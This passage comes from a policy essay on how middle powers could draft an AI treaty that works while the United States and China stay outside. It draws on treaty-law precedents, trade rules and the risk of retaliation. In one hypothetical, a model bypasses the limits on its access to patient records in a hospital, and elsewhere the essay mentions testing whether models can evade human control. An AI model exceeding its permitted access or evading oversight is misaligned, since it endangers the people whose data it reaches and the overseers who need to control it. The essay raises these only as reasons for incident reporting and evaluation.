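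Javadi thinks the United States, China and many European countries might refuse a strong UN treaty on AI, as the nuclear-armed states and their allies refused the nuclear weapons ban. He would still prefer a binding treaty with fewer parties, which could then work towards universal membership. He doesn't explain why the missing states would eventually join, and the nuclear ban is not an encouraging precedent.

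Conjecture, the London AI company where Miotti worked when he published his draft, has since proposed that middle powers form a coalition to pressure the United States and China. Members would use trade restrictions and, if necessary, tougher sanctions to deter any country from building superintelligence. This answer is more serious because it gives the two powers a reason to change course, but it depends on leverage that middle powers may not have. Dutch chip-making machines would give them some, yet most of these countries depend on American chips and AI models, and many depend on American military protection.

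If a treaty is meant to halt frontier development, Scher and colleagues are right that it needs both the United States and China. But by their own estimates, a halt by those two would fail within a couple of years unless other countries joined. That makes restraint by other countries worth having and gives middle powers a reason to agree to it first. Scher and colleagues may see no need to hurry, because they expect most other countries to sign up once the two powers have agreed. That seems plausible for Iceland, but less so for France or the United Arab Emirates, which are investing heavily in AI and may have more to give up by then.

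Some work can also begin before anyone agrees to a halt. Scher and colleagues recommend immediate steps that include locating AI chips, developing chips that can prove their location, running trial verification projects and recruiting experts. They address several of these steps to the American government, but other countries could do many of them together, and a treaty in force could provide the budget and staff. They also want measures ready for rapid adoption when world leaders decide to act, and an organisation that already had trained inspectors would save time then.

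The United States and China might still insist on a new treaty that gave them control, as the institute's draft does, and set the earlier one aside. A middle-power treaty should therefore let its inspectors, data and testing methods pass to a successor organisation. That would preserve much of the treaty's value even if neither country ever joined it.

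## Making the treaty work while the two powers are absent

An AI treaty that needed twenty ratifications would probably take more than a year to enter into force after opening for signature. Drafters can let willing states start work during that time. Drafters also need to choose duties worth performing even if the United States and China never join, because some duties would protect the parties anyway and others might only hold them back.

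### Applying part of the treaty early

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, and the treaty itself can provide for this. The International Law Commission's non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains what this involves. The Commission is a group of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to clarify international law.

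Provisional application creates legal obligations. A state that breaks a duty it is applying provisionally is responsible for the breach, as it would be under a treaty in force, and it cannot use its own laws as an excuse. These obligations are much stronger than a signatory's duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, a government can end provisional application simply by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission considered adding a notice period and decided against it.

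Provisional application can continue after the treaty enters into force for states that have not yet ratified it, and states that took no part in the negotiations can use it too. A future American president who doubted that two-thirds of the Senate would approve an AI treaty might therefore apply its article on incident reporting provisionally, if American law allowed it. The Commission warns that provisional application must not be used to bypass domestic procedures, and senators would surely agree.

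Drafters have several clauses to choose from, most of them in the guide's annex.

| Treaty | What a state can apply early | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013), Article 23 | Articles 6 and 7, on banned arms transfers and export risks | By declaration, on signing or ratifying |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Article 18 | Article 1, the basic ban | By declaration, on ratifying |
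| Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), Article 41 | The whole agreement | By written notice |
| Energy Charter Treaty (1994), Article 45 | The whole treaty | Automatically on signing, unless the state opts out |

The Arms Trade Treaty is the best model for an AI treaty. Its drafters picked out articles that a state could carry out alone, since a government can refuse a dangerous arms export without waiting for a secretariat or a meeting of the parties. An AI treaty could do the same with incident reporting and testing before release.

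The Council of Europe used provisional application to begin a reform that one member was holding up. Protocol 14, which reformed procedure at the European Court of Human Rights, needed ratification by every member, and by 2009 only Russia had not ratified it. In May that year the members agreed in Madrid that any of them could accept certain parts of the protocol immediately. The International Law Commission lists ten that did, including Germany, Spain and Britain. Russia ratified in February 2010, and the protocol entered into force that June. Provisional application may have helped persuade Russia by showing that its refusal no longer blocked the reform, but Russia had also been seeking assurances about how the court would handle cases against it.

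### The warning from Yukos

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investment in energy. Under Article 45, each signatory applied the whole treaty provisionally from the day it signed, to the extent that doing so was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could opt out by declaration. Norway, Iceland and Australia did so, according to *The Yukos Interim Awards on Jurisdiction and Admissibility Confirms Provisional Application* (Giorgetti, 2010). Russia signed in December 1994 without opting out and never ratified.

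In 2005 three shareholders in Yukos, once Russia's largest private oil company, claimed under the Energy Charter Treaty that Russia had expropriated their investment. Russia replied that its laws did not let arbitrators decide such disputes, so the treaty's arbitration article had never applied to it. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2009, holding that under Article 45 a signatory provisionally applied either the whole treaty or none of it. The only question was therefore whether Russian law permitted provisional application in general. It clearly did, since Russia was provisionally applying 45 treaties at the time. In 2014 the tribunal awarded the shareholders about $50 billion.

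A Dutch court quashed the award in 2016 after comparing the arbitration article on its own with Russian law and finding a conflict (Voon and Mitchell 2018, *Ending International Investment Agreements*). An appeal court reinstated the award in 2020. In 2021 the country's highest court definitively rejected Russia's objections to the appeal court's reading of the treaty, but sent back a separate claim of fraud (Dutch Supreme Court, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*). The fraud claim failed in October 2025 (Wilts 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*).

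Russia had tried to leave in August 2009 by announcing that it would not ratify. Its provisional application ended sixty days later, but Article 45 protected investments made before then for another twenty years, until October 2029. Russia could have opted out of this rule too, but had not.

The Yukos shareholders have been awarded far more than they have collected. With interest and penalties, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, and the shareholders have recovered about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks (The Moscow Times, *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute*, 2026). Russia is still appealing against enforcement in England (Simson, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, 2026), and a federal court in Washington paused the American case in November 2026 (Dreid, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award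 Suit*, 2026).

An AI treaty can avoid most of this trouble by letting each state choose early application in a separate declaration, covering only articles the treaty lists by number. If domestic law limits what a government can do, the government should set out those limits in the declaration, so that nobody has to reconstruct them fifteen years later. Because an AI treaty has no investors to protect, it does not need private arbitration or obligations that continue for twenty years after a state leaves.

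Automatic application would also discourage the two powers from signing. Voon and Mitchell suggest that the Yukos award may make states reconsider treaties that impose obligations through provisional application. A government might sign an AI treaty to show support and leave ratification to its successor, but it would probably not sign if its signature bound it the same day.

### A preparatory commission

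Provisional application gives states duties but no organisation. The test ban's signatories therefore set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that gets a treaty's institutions ready. They founded it on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. It has a plenary of all the signatories and a technical secretariat in Vienna (UNODA). It could begin work without any further ratifications, and it has the legal standing to make agreements with the countries that host its equipment.

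The commission has built nearly all of a worldwide monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force. Carlson reports that in March 2019, 297 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were certified, 9 were awaiting certification, 6 were under construction and 25 were still only planned. The 2018 budget was $132 million, which signatories share on the scale that sets UN dues. The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and many member states run national data centres to use its data.

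The United States has helped to pay for this throughout. The Trump administration promised to keep supporting the commission and its monitoring even in the 2018 policy document that ruled out ratification. A government that rejects a treaty's prohibitions may still want the information collected under it, and incident reports about AI could appeal to governments in a similar way.

But the commission cannot carry out the treaty's inspections or rule on whether a state has conducted a test, because those powers begin only at entry into force. Some members have asked whether it should routinely share data from its stations, since its mandate is to prepare for the treaty. Carlson thinks this reading of the mandate is far too narrow, because nobody can prepare a monitoring system without running it. The resolution founding an AI commission should therefore say that the commission may operate its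 systems as well as prepare them. The commission could then agree on a format for incident reports, open a secure channel for them, train evaluators and run trial tests of models while governments were still ratifying.

An AI treaty would be harder to fund than the test ban, which both powers had signed. The United States and China together pay about 42 per cent of UN dues. Without them, every other country would have to pay about 70 per cent more to raise the same sum, and the treaty would start with only some of those countries, so its commission would have to begin much smaller. The founding resolution should also allow non-signatories to observe and contribute, because a Chinese or American laboratory might take part in a technical exercise long before its government considered signing.

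### Letting each state waive the conditions for itself

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, offers a third way to start early. Its negotiators disagreed in 1967 about whether it should bind anyone before the whole region had joined. They set conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region and ratification of the treaty's protocols by all the nuclear powers, but let each ratifying state waive any or all of the conditions for itself.

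Mexico waived all the conditions for entry into force, and in April 1968 the treaty took effect between Mexico and El Salvador. A year later eleven states had waived the conditions, the number needed to set up the treaty's agency. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither waived the conditions, so the treaty did not bind them. Argentina signed but did not ratify. All three fully accepted the treaty in 1994, and Cuba became the last state in the region to join in 2002. By 1979 all the nuclear powers, including China in 1974, had ratified a protocol that forbids them to use nuclear weapons against the parties.

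Brazil and Argentina changed their minds after they returned to civilian rule and agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The waiver did not cause this change, but it let them join a treaty that had already been working for 25 years, without anyone having to renegotiate it.

Under Tlatelolco, a state's waiver affects only its relations with other states that have waived, so no one else has a reason to object. The waivers proposed for the test ban, by contrast, would need every ratifying state to agree. An AI treaty could make ratification by the United States and China a condition of entry into force and let each state waive that condition for itself. Norway could waive it and be bound as soon as enough other states had done so. France could ratify without a waiver and be bound only after the two powers had ratified, which might suit a government that supports the treaty but worries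 about its own AI companies.

The drawback is that France could take credit for ratifying while remaining bound to nothing, as Brazil did for 26 years. If Germany, Canada and Singapore made the same choice, the treaty would have an impressive list of members but little force. A better design would bind every member to the duties that work without the two powers and attach the condition only to the expensive ones.

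### Which AI duties work without the two powers

A simple way to sort the candidate duties is by whether each party would benefit from performing them even if neither the United States nor China ever joined.

| Duty | If both powers stay out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents to other parties | Useful | Misses incidents inside foreign companies |
| Sharing evaluations of models | Useful | Evaluators may get only outside access |
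| Common rules for models sold or run on parties' territory | Useful | Suppliers may delay or withhold products |
| Keeping model weights secure | Mostly useful | Costs fall on the few parties with advanced models |
| Capping parties' own training runs | Little benefit, and a possible handicap | Leaves most frontier training untouched |
| Banning the use of models above a set size | A serious handicap | Cuts parties off from tools that everyone else has |

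Incident reporting would be useful even between two countries. If a Danish hospital found an American model bypassing the limits on its access to patient records, Denmark could warn Kenya and Singapore. Hospitals there might be running the same model and could check their systems the same day. The pilot programme that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October would start this kind of exchange without a treaty. A binding duty to report would add deadlines and require each party to make companies on its territory report incidents. The parties would still learn little about failures inside laboratories in California or Beijing unless they also required that information from anyone selling to them.

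Sharing evaluations has the clearest financial case, because each country would otherwise need its own team to run the same tests on the same few models. Parties could divide the work, with one testing whether models help with cyberattacks and another testing how they behave in the parties' languages. The results would cover only the models that companies offered for sale or agreed to submit. A company could still use a more capable system internally without evaluators outside its home country knowing.

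Rules for models sold or run on the parties' territory are the most powerful of these duties because they also cover models made in absent states. A treaty adds to national law here because a supplier finds it harder to refuse a test that twenty governments require than one that only Iceland requires. How far parties can push foreign suppliers is a question about the treatment of non-parties, but the parties need nobody else's consent to apply a common minimum at home.

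Caps on training, by contrast, would achieve little without the United States and China, which have roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power on the estimates given earlier. Even a cap on every other country would leave most of that power unrestricted. A French company would have to stop at the limit while its American rivals trained larger models and sold them in France, so France would lose a company and its citizens would be hardly any safer.

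There are two decent arguments for including a cap anyway. It would stop an American company from moving its largest training runs to Norway or the United Arab Emirates if Washington restricted them at home. It would also assure the two powers that nobody else would overtake them during a pause. Both arguments depend on the United States or China restricting itself, so a cap on everyone else would achieve little until one of them does.

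The treaty should include a cap that takes effect only once the United States and China have both accepted equivalent limits. Parties would agree now on the limit and on how to check it. This is a conditional obligation, a duty that starts, stops or loosens depending on what a specified other state does.

### How earlier conditional obligations performed

#### The Hague Conventions

The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare set rules for treating prisoners and people under occupation. Under Article 2, the rules applied only between parties, and only if every state fighting in the war was a party. Serbia and Montenegro had signed but not ratified the convention when the First World War began, so the 1907 rules did not formally apply even between Germany, France and Britain, which had all ratified it.

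The damage was smaller than it might have been. An earlier version from 1899 contained most of the same rules, and the warring governments kept accusing one another of breaking them. After the Second World War, defendants at Nuremberg argued that the convention had not applied because some of the belligerents were not parties. The tribunal answered that by 1939 the convention's rules had become binding on everyone as custom. An AI treaty could not rely on custom in the same way, because states had followed many of the Hague rules for decades but have no settled practice on frontier models.

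Governments later abandoned the clause. Under the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, the rules stayed in force between the parties even if a non-party joined the fighting. The 1949 Geneva Conventions go further by also binding parties towards a non-party that accepts and applies the rules. An AI treaty could use the same idea. If the United States adopted equivalent limits in its own law and let others check them, the treaty could count this towards the conditions for starting the cap, even if the Senate never voted on the treaty.

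#### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and eventually dozens of other states joined with reservations that made the ban reciprocal. It bound them only towards other parties, and stopped binding them towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies broke it. For these states, the protocol was in effect a promise not to use such weapons first. The reservations probably brought in governments that would have refused an unconditional ban, but they also gave those governments a reason to keep stockpiles for retaliation.

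The Geneva Protocol has a mixed record. Italy, a party, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but did not ratify until 1970, used gas in China. Neither victim could retaliate in kind. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had large stocks of chemical weapons in the Second World War and did not use them against one another's armies. The United States did not become a party until 1975, so fear of retaliation probably did more than the protocol to prevent their use.

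That result is discouraging for middle powers, because a reciprocal promise deters a rival only if the rival fears what happens when the promise lapses. Neither the United States nor China would fear Norway being free to train a larger model. A condition in an AI treaty can protect the parties from being left behind, but it will do little to restrain the states outside.

#### The London Naval Treaty

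The second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, is the closest precedent for an adjustable limit. Japan had walked out of the talks that January. The treaty limited the guns on new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches unless all the powers in the previous naval treaty, including Japan, agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937. The limit rose because Japan refused.

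The United States redesigned its new *North Carolina* class to carry 16-inch guns. Britain had needed to order guns for its *King George V* class before the deadline, so it kept to 14 inches. The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons. When Japan would not say what it was building, the three parties used another clause to raise this limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. Japan was building the *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons.

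The clauses did keep three parties inside one treaty for as long as peace lasted, and let them respond to Japan together without anyone having to withdraw. But the higher limits gave Japan no reason to join, and the adjustment came too late for Britain and was too small to match what Japan was secretly building.

An AI treaty would face the same difficulties, and they would arise faster. The condition for loosening a limit should depend on something parties can check, such as a published law or a model on sale, because they may never learn about a secret training run. Parties also have to decide before companies commit money to chips and buildings. The treaty needs a way to tighten a limit again, since the London limits only rose.

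A London clause would suit duties that the absent powers currently observe. For example, parties might promise to keep humans in control of military decisions that use AI, which Trump and Xi have reportedly accepted too. The treaty could let a party that feared being bound alone suspend its promise if either power openly dropped its own. The clause would not suit a training cap, because American and Chinese companies already train larger models than any middle power does. If the cap loosened whenever they exceeded it, it would loosen as soon as the treaty took effect.

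### Too many conditions, or too few

Negotiators could easily overuse these devices. Finance ministries will ask for a condition on every duty that costs money, and negotiators may agree to avoid an argument. If incident reporting, evaluation and rules for models on sale all had to wait for the United States and China, the treaty could enter into force with twenty parties but no duties in effect. This would repeat the test ban's problem within the treaty's own articles, because the two powers could block every duty even though they could not block the treaty itself. Incident reporting and shared evaluation should therefore have no such conditions.

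The five departures from the Mine Ban Convention show the opposite problem. The convention bans landmines completely, whatever a party's neighbours do, and allows no reservations. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland accepted these terms until Russia, which never joined, began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The convention gave them no way to suspend only the ban on holding and using mines, so they withdrew from the whole convention, including its other duties.

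A condition might have kept the five departing members in the convention, still bound not to export mines and to help victims. It might also have weakened the ban much earlier, because many states have a dangerous neighbour outside the convention. Supporters could reasonably have preferred to lose five members than to write an exception that many more might use. An AI treaty would give up very little by adding a condition to its training cap, because the cap has little value without the two powers.

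Withdrawal terms matter here because they let a party leave if the conditions stop working for it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how much notice a party to a training cap should have to give. He imagines a non-party suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the leading parties. Because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, he recommends four months' notice, which would let the parties stay ahead. That is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had shorter periods.

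Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have all signed and that any states outside are well behind. If the two powers are absent, the states outside are well ahead from the start, so a four-month withdrawal period would not preserve anyone's lead. A longer period, perhaps a year, would be better for reporting and evaluation, because other parties would need time to replace the departing country's evaluators. A party should be able to suspend its duty to observe the cap quickly while staying in the treaty. The treaty could require it to name the event that justified the suspension, and the suspension could end after a year unless the party renewed it.

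Drafters should not rely on general treaty law to supply such an exit. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change. Finke thinks that a non-party gaining a realistic chance to overtake the parties could qualify. That would be very hard to argue if every party had signed knowing that the United States and China were outside the treaty and leading in AI.

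A fixed expiry date is another option. Finke favours a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when restrictions can safely end, but warns that companies confident of the end date would spend that time preparing to expand. For a dormant cap, the period should run from the day the cap takes effect, or it might expire before either power had agreed to anything. The duties that work without the two powers need no expiry date, but the parties should review them every couple of years because the models they cover will have changed.

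## Terms for states that stay outside

The parties to an AI treaty could not place duties on the United States or China without their consent, but they could decide what outsiders may sell to them and on what terms. As the ten-state game showed, a state normally loses by joining a treaty that is already in force. Members can change that by putting outsiders at a disadvantage or by offering benefits to states that join. The Montreal Protocol's parties did both, and every UN member has since joined.

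### How Montreal restricted trade with non-parties

UNEP's *Article 4* gives the trade rules as governments adopted them in 1987. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From January 1993, developing countries inside the protocol could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Industrialised parties still could, but from that date those exports counted against their limits. The parties also had three years to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Any party that accepted the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties.

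Parties also had to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making the chemicals, and stop giving new subsidies or credits for equipment that would help a non-party make them. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt, so parties could still help non-parties pollute less.

The parties later tightened these rules. The amended version, also published by UNEP, bans all parties from exporting to non-parties and covers more chemicals. A state that has joined the protocol still counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. An AI treaty that added stricter duties over time could copy this rule to prevent countries from accepting only the mildest duties while keeping every privilege of membership.

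The Montreal Protocol required its parties to consider whether to ban goods from non-parties that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 the parties decided this was not feasible, since customs officers cannot detect a solvent that has evaporated. They could not detect which AI model had helped to design a car part either. An AI treaty should therefore restrict trade only in models and the services that run them.

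Article 4 also let a non-party avoid the trade bans without joining if a meeting of the parties found, from data the state had submitted, that it fully complied with the protocol's controls. The 1987 version then allowed imports from that state, and the amended version also allows exports to it.

### Why China and India joined

The Montreal Protocol could not succeed without China and India, which on one estimate would have accounted for a third of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the main controlled chemicals) by 2008. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) traces how the two countries came to join. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period before their limits applied, but by 1989 only three of the heavy CFC users among them had joined: Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

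The trade rules gave importing countries a reason to join, because membership protected their supply. But China and India could make their own CFCs. DeSombre points out that they could also have supplied other countries outside the protocol, forming a second trading bloc that might have undermined it.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million over three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined, with China and India chiefly in mind. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote needs a majority within each group as well as two-thirds overall. China joined the protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

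The fund was probably the main reason China and India joined. Both had asked for money and technology, and they joined after the other governments agreed to provide them. In *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, de Anzizu (2023) credits the trade rules for the protocol's universal membership, but that explanation seems too simple for countries that could supply themselves. The trade rules may still have affected the timing, since India joined six months before the 1993 export restrictions, and they made it harder for any producer to stay outside and sell to the protocol's members. The grace period seems to have had little effect by itself, although China and India might well have refused the money without it.

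By early 1999 industrialised countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund. Some recipients exploited it. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) while building others, and the executive committee eventually refused to fund such projects. A fund under an AI treaty would need a similar rule, so that no country could claim money for closing one risky project while starting another.

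### Why the United States wanted the ozone treaty

American companies had commercial reasons to support the Montreal Protocol. The United States had banned CFC propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, as the OECD notes, and stricter domestic rules seemed likely to follow. According to DeSombre, the industry's trade association and DuPont, the largest American producer, backed international limits so that foreign competitors would face the same costs that American companies expected to bear at home. Producers could also hope to sell substitutes worldwide once countries had to stop using CFCs. DuPont stopped researching substitutes around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when a treaty looked likely.

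Even so, the United States at first opposed the fund, fearing that it would have to pay for other environmental treaties in the same way.

American AI companies face few comparable limits in federal law, so a treaty would mostly add restrictions instead of spreading existing ones to their competitors. The companies also have no obvious substitute to sell once a treaty restricted frontier models. The administration, meanwhile, sees global rules as a threat to America's lead in AI. But if Congress or several large states made testing compulsory, the companies might want their foreign competitors to face the same tests, and the government might listen to them.

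The Montreal Protocol's parties also had more leverage than an AI treaty's parties would have. They included the United States and most of the world's large consumers of CFCs, and they were trying to attract countries whose industries were still small. The United States and China make nearly all the leading AI models, and the parties to a treaty without them would mostly be their customers.

### Equivalence and observer seats

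Customers can still set conditions on what they buy without requiring the seller's government to join. For example, CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, requires permits for that trade, but Article X lets a party accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party if the documents substantially conform to the convention's requirements.

Wildlife traders abused this rule by routing banned goods through non-parties to obtain papers that looked legal. De Anzizu writes that the parties responded in 1994 by accepting a non-party's documents only if that state had told the CITES secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

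A second model is the Basel Convention, which bans trade in hazardous waste with non-parties but lets parties make separate agreements with them if the standards are no weaker than its own. De Anzizu thinks the convention is weaker than CITES in this respect because its secretariat has no comparable control over what the states do. The United States signed the convention in 1990 and has never ratified it, but it trades waste with several parties under such agreements. These agreements have kept some American trade within agreed standards, but they have also removed one of the reasons to ratify.

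Observer status is a more limited offer to states that stay outside. Article 11 of the Montreal Protocol lets any non-party attend meetings of the parties as an observer. An AI treaty could give the United States and China the same right. Their officials could then hear how the parties interpret the rules and tell them about American and Chinese testing methods.

Admitting outside states as observers carries some risk, because they may influence the rules without joining. The United States attended the International Criminal Court's 2010 review conference as an observer and took an active part in talks on the crime of aggression. The amendment adopted there does not let the court try nationals of non-parties for that crime. An AI treaty could open its technical meetings to any state but reserve detailed incident reports and negotiations over new rules for members. It could also ask each observer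 to name an official to receive urgent warnings, which would take little effort and be useful in an emergency.

### The same devices in an AI treaty

| Device | Who among the likely parties could use it | Main cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Market access conditional on testing | The EU above all, then Canada, Australia and Singapore | Late or withheld models, and possible retaliation |
| Recognition of a non-party's evaluations | All parties, deciding together | Staff to check foreign tests, and less pressure on outsiders to join |
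| Incident data and evaluation capacity for members | Countries with evaluators or money to spare, such as Canada, Singapore and Norway | A shared budget, and the work of protecting secrets |
| Limits on chip-making inputs | The Netherlands and Germany, with Japan and South Korea if they joined | Lost exports, and possibly lost access to American parts |

Suppose a company in California wants to sell a new model to German hospitals. Under the first device, evaluators from any party would test the model, and a pass would let the company sell it in every party's territory. Under the second, the company could instead submit results from an official American test that the parties had recognised. If it did neither, the hospitals could not buy the model. A French company would have to pass the same test.

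If the United States joined, its official evaluators' results would count without a separate decision by the parties, and it would have a vote on what the tests required. The vote may matter more, since American companies would otherwise have to follow rules that other governments had written.

Under CITES, each party decides whether to accept a non-party's documents, while the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties required a decision by a meeting of the parties. An AI treaty should follow the Montreal Protocol. If each party decided for itself, the United States could press them one at a time to accept weak tests, and Kenya or Iceland would find it hard to refuse. The parties could vote by a two-thirds majority to recognise a foreign testing system for, say, two years, after checking a sample of its results. The decision should apply only to named tests and institutions, because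 a country may test well for whether an AI can help with cyberattacks but not test at all for whether it can evade human control.

The third device comes closest to the Multilateral Fund, but it would appeal to different countries. Many smaller states want technical capacity and have almost none, while the United States and China already have far more than the parties could offer them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, in consultations before a UN dialogue on AI in 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others chose safety. Offering trained evaluators and money to run tests could therefore bring in countries the treaty needs to increase its membership and market size.

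Urgent warnings should go to everyone, including the United States and China, because a company in one of those countries may be the only one able to fix the fault. Members could keep the detailed reports, the test materials and the evaluators' help for themselves.

Chip-making inputs would be the hardest lever to use, although they look like the strongest. The Dutch company ASML controls what the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the bottleneck in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips. The Netherlands already denies China ASML's most advanced machines, so it could offer Beijing nothing new except relaxing those controls, which Washington would fight. Denying machines to the United States would barely reduce its supply of AI chips, since Taiwan makes most of them. To put pressure on Washington, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan, and even then the machines already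 installed would keep working for some time.

Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment, materials and memory, but neither backed the September Call for control of frontier models when the call was launched.

### What trade law allows

De Anzizu argues that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow treaties to restrict trade with non-parties, provided that the restrictions mirror those the parties apply to each other. Her paper is an environmental law group's briefing for negotiators. The WTO has never ruled on a treaty clause of this kind, but it has ruled on a national measure that raised much the same question. In 1998 its Appellate Body rejected an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in essentially the same way as the United States. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that required only comparably effective protection, after the United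 States had made serious efforts to negotiate.

The shrimp case suggests that an AI treaty should require models to be tested regardless of the seller's nationality. A clause that required the same test of every model, and accepted any foreign test that worked as well, would be much easier to defend than one that banned American models because the United States had not joined.

Most companies sell access to their models as an online service, so the WTO's agreement on services would often apply instead of its rules on goods. Under that agreement, a country that recognises some members' standards must give other members a fair chance to negotiate similar recognition. The treaty's equivalence procedure would provide that chance.

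Export limits on chip-making inputs would be harder to justify, because WTO rules generally forbid export bans. The Netherlands would have to rely on the security exception, as governments usually do for such controls. Using that exception to push an ally into a treaty would be awkward.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the WTO's procurement agreement and the EU's own law also limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers in government purchasing. It recommends using the security exceptions and basing decisions on security, performance and reciprocity, not on nationality alone.

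Even a legal victory might achieve little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since late 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing. The parties should also expect the United States to answer a rule it dislikes with measures of its own.

### Retaliation, and what middle powers can sustain

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. The order showed how quickly the United States could retaliate against other countries, though it was not retaliation for anything the partner countries had done.

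Brookings expects the United States to react even to a carefully framed joint effort by middle powers to build their own AI capacity. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. A treaty that restricted the sale of American models would give it a stronger motive to do so. Estonia or Latvia might well value American military protection more than any AI testing rule.

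Brookings does not think that middle powers can match the United States or China at every level of AI, or that they should try to do without the two countries. A serious joint effort in robotics and industrial AI alone would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funding is in the tens of billions. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. By contrast, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 80 companies in Europe presented projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, and that Mistral and ASML agreed in December to develop European computing capacity.

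Brookings thinks middle powers can sustain enough capacity and choice to bargain. Public buying is their largest resource, since EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Brookings suggests that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another in fields where control matters more than price, such as hospitals, power grids and telecommunications. An AI treaty could start its testing rule in the same fields, because governments are often the customers and could keep an older system running if a supplier withheld a new model.

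*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), argues that middle powers' best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. That gap would largely determine whether a party to the treaty could keep a testing rule. If free Chinese or European models were nearly as good, a party could refuse an untested American model and lose little. If the gap were wide, the party's companies and hospitals would fall behind, and its government would soon come under pressure to drop the rule.

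Winter-Levy considers control of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, mainly for keeping access to the best AI systems. Brookings lists many of the same strengths but warns against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. That caution seems right for a treaty. A threat to withhold chipmaking machines would give Washington a reason to retaliate against all the parties, though only one or two of them could carry it out. The Netherlands loses nothing by leaving the subject out of the text, since other states would still know that it has ASML.

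The treaty could instead promise help to any party that a foreign government cut off because of the testing rule. The other parties could give it computing time and access to any models they ran themselves. This would not replace American supply for long, but it might help a small country get through a dispute of a few months.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States can also attract the likely parties with its own groupings. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task. It proposes five working groups, on subjects including "pro-innovation" policy and AI security. The participants have discussed what these groups could deliver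 within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined the initiative in June, so the countries with the largest market and the main leverage over chip-making were already working with Washington when the September Call appeared. Anews reported in November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expected to sign the declaration, but The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* still listed ten signatories the following week.

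Pax Silica offers its members practical benefits. One project would speed up shipments of AI goods between trusted partners by approving them in advance, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centres with American chips, may want faster shipments more than a share in a testing programme.

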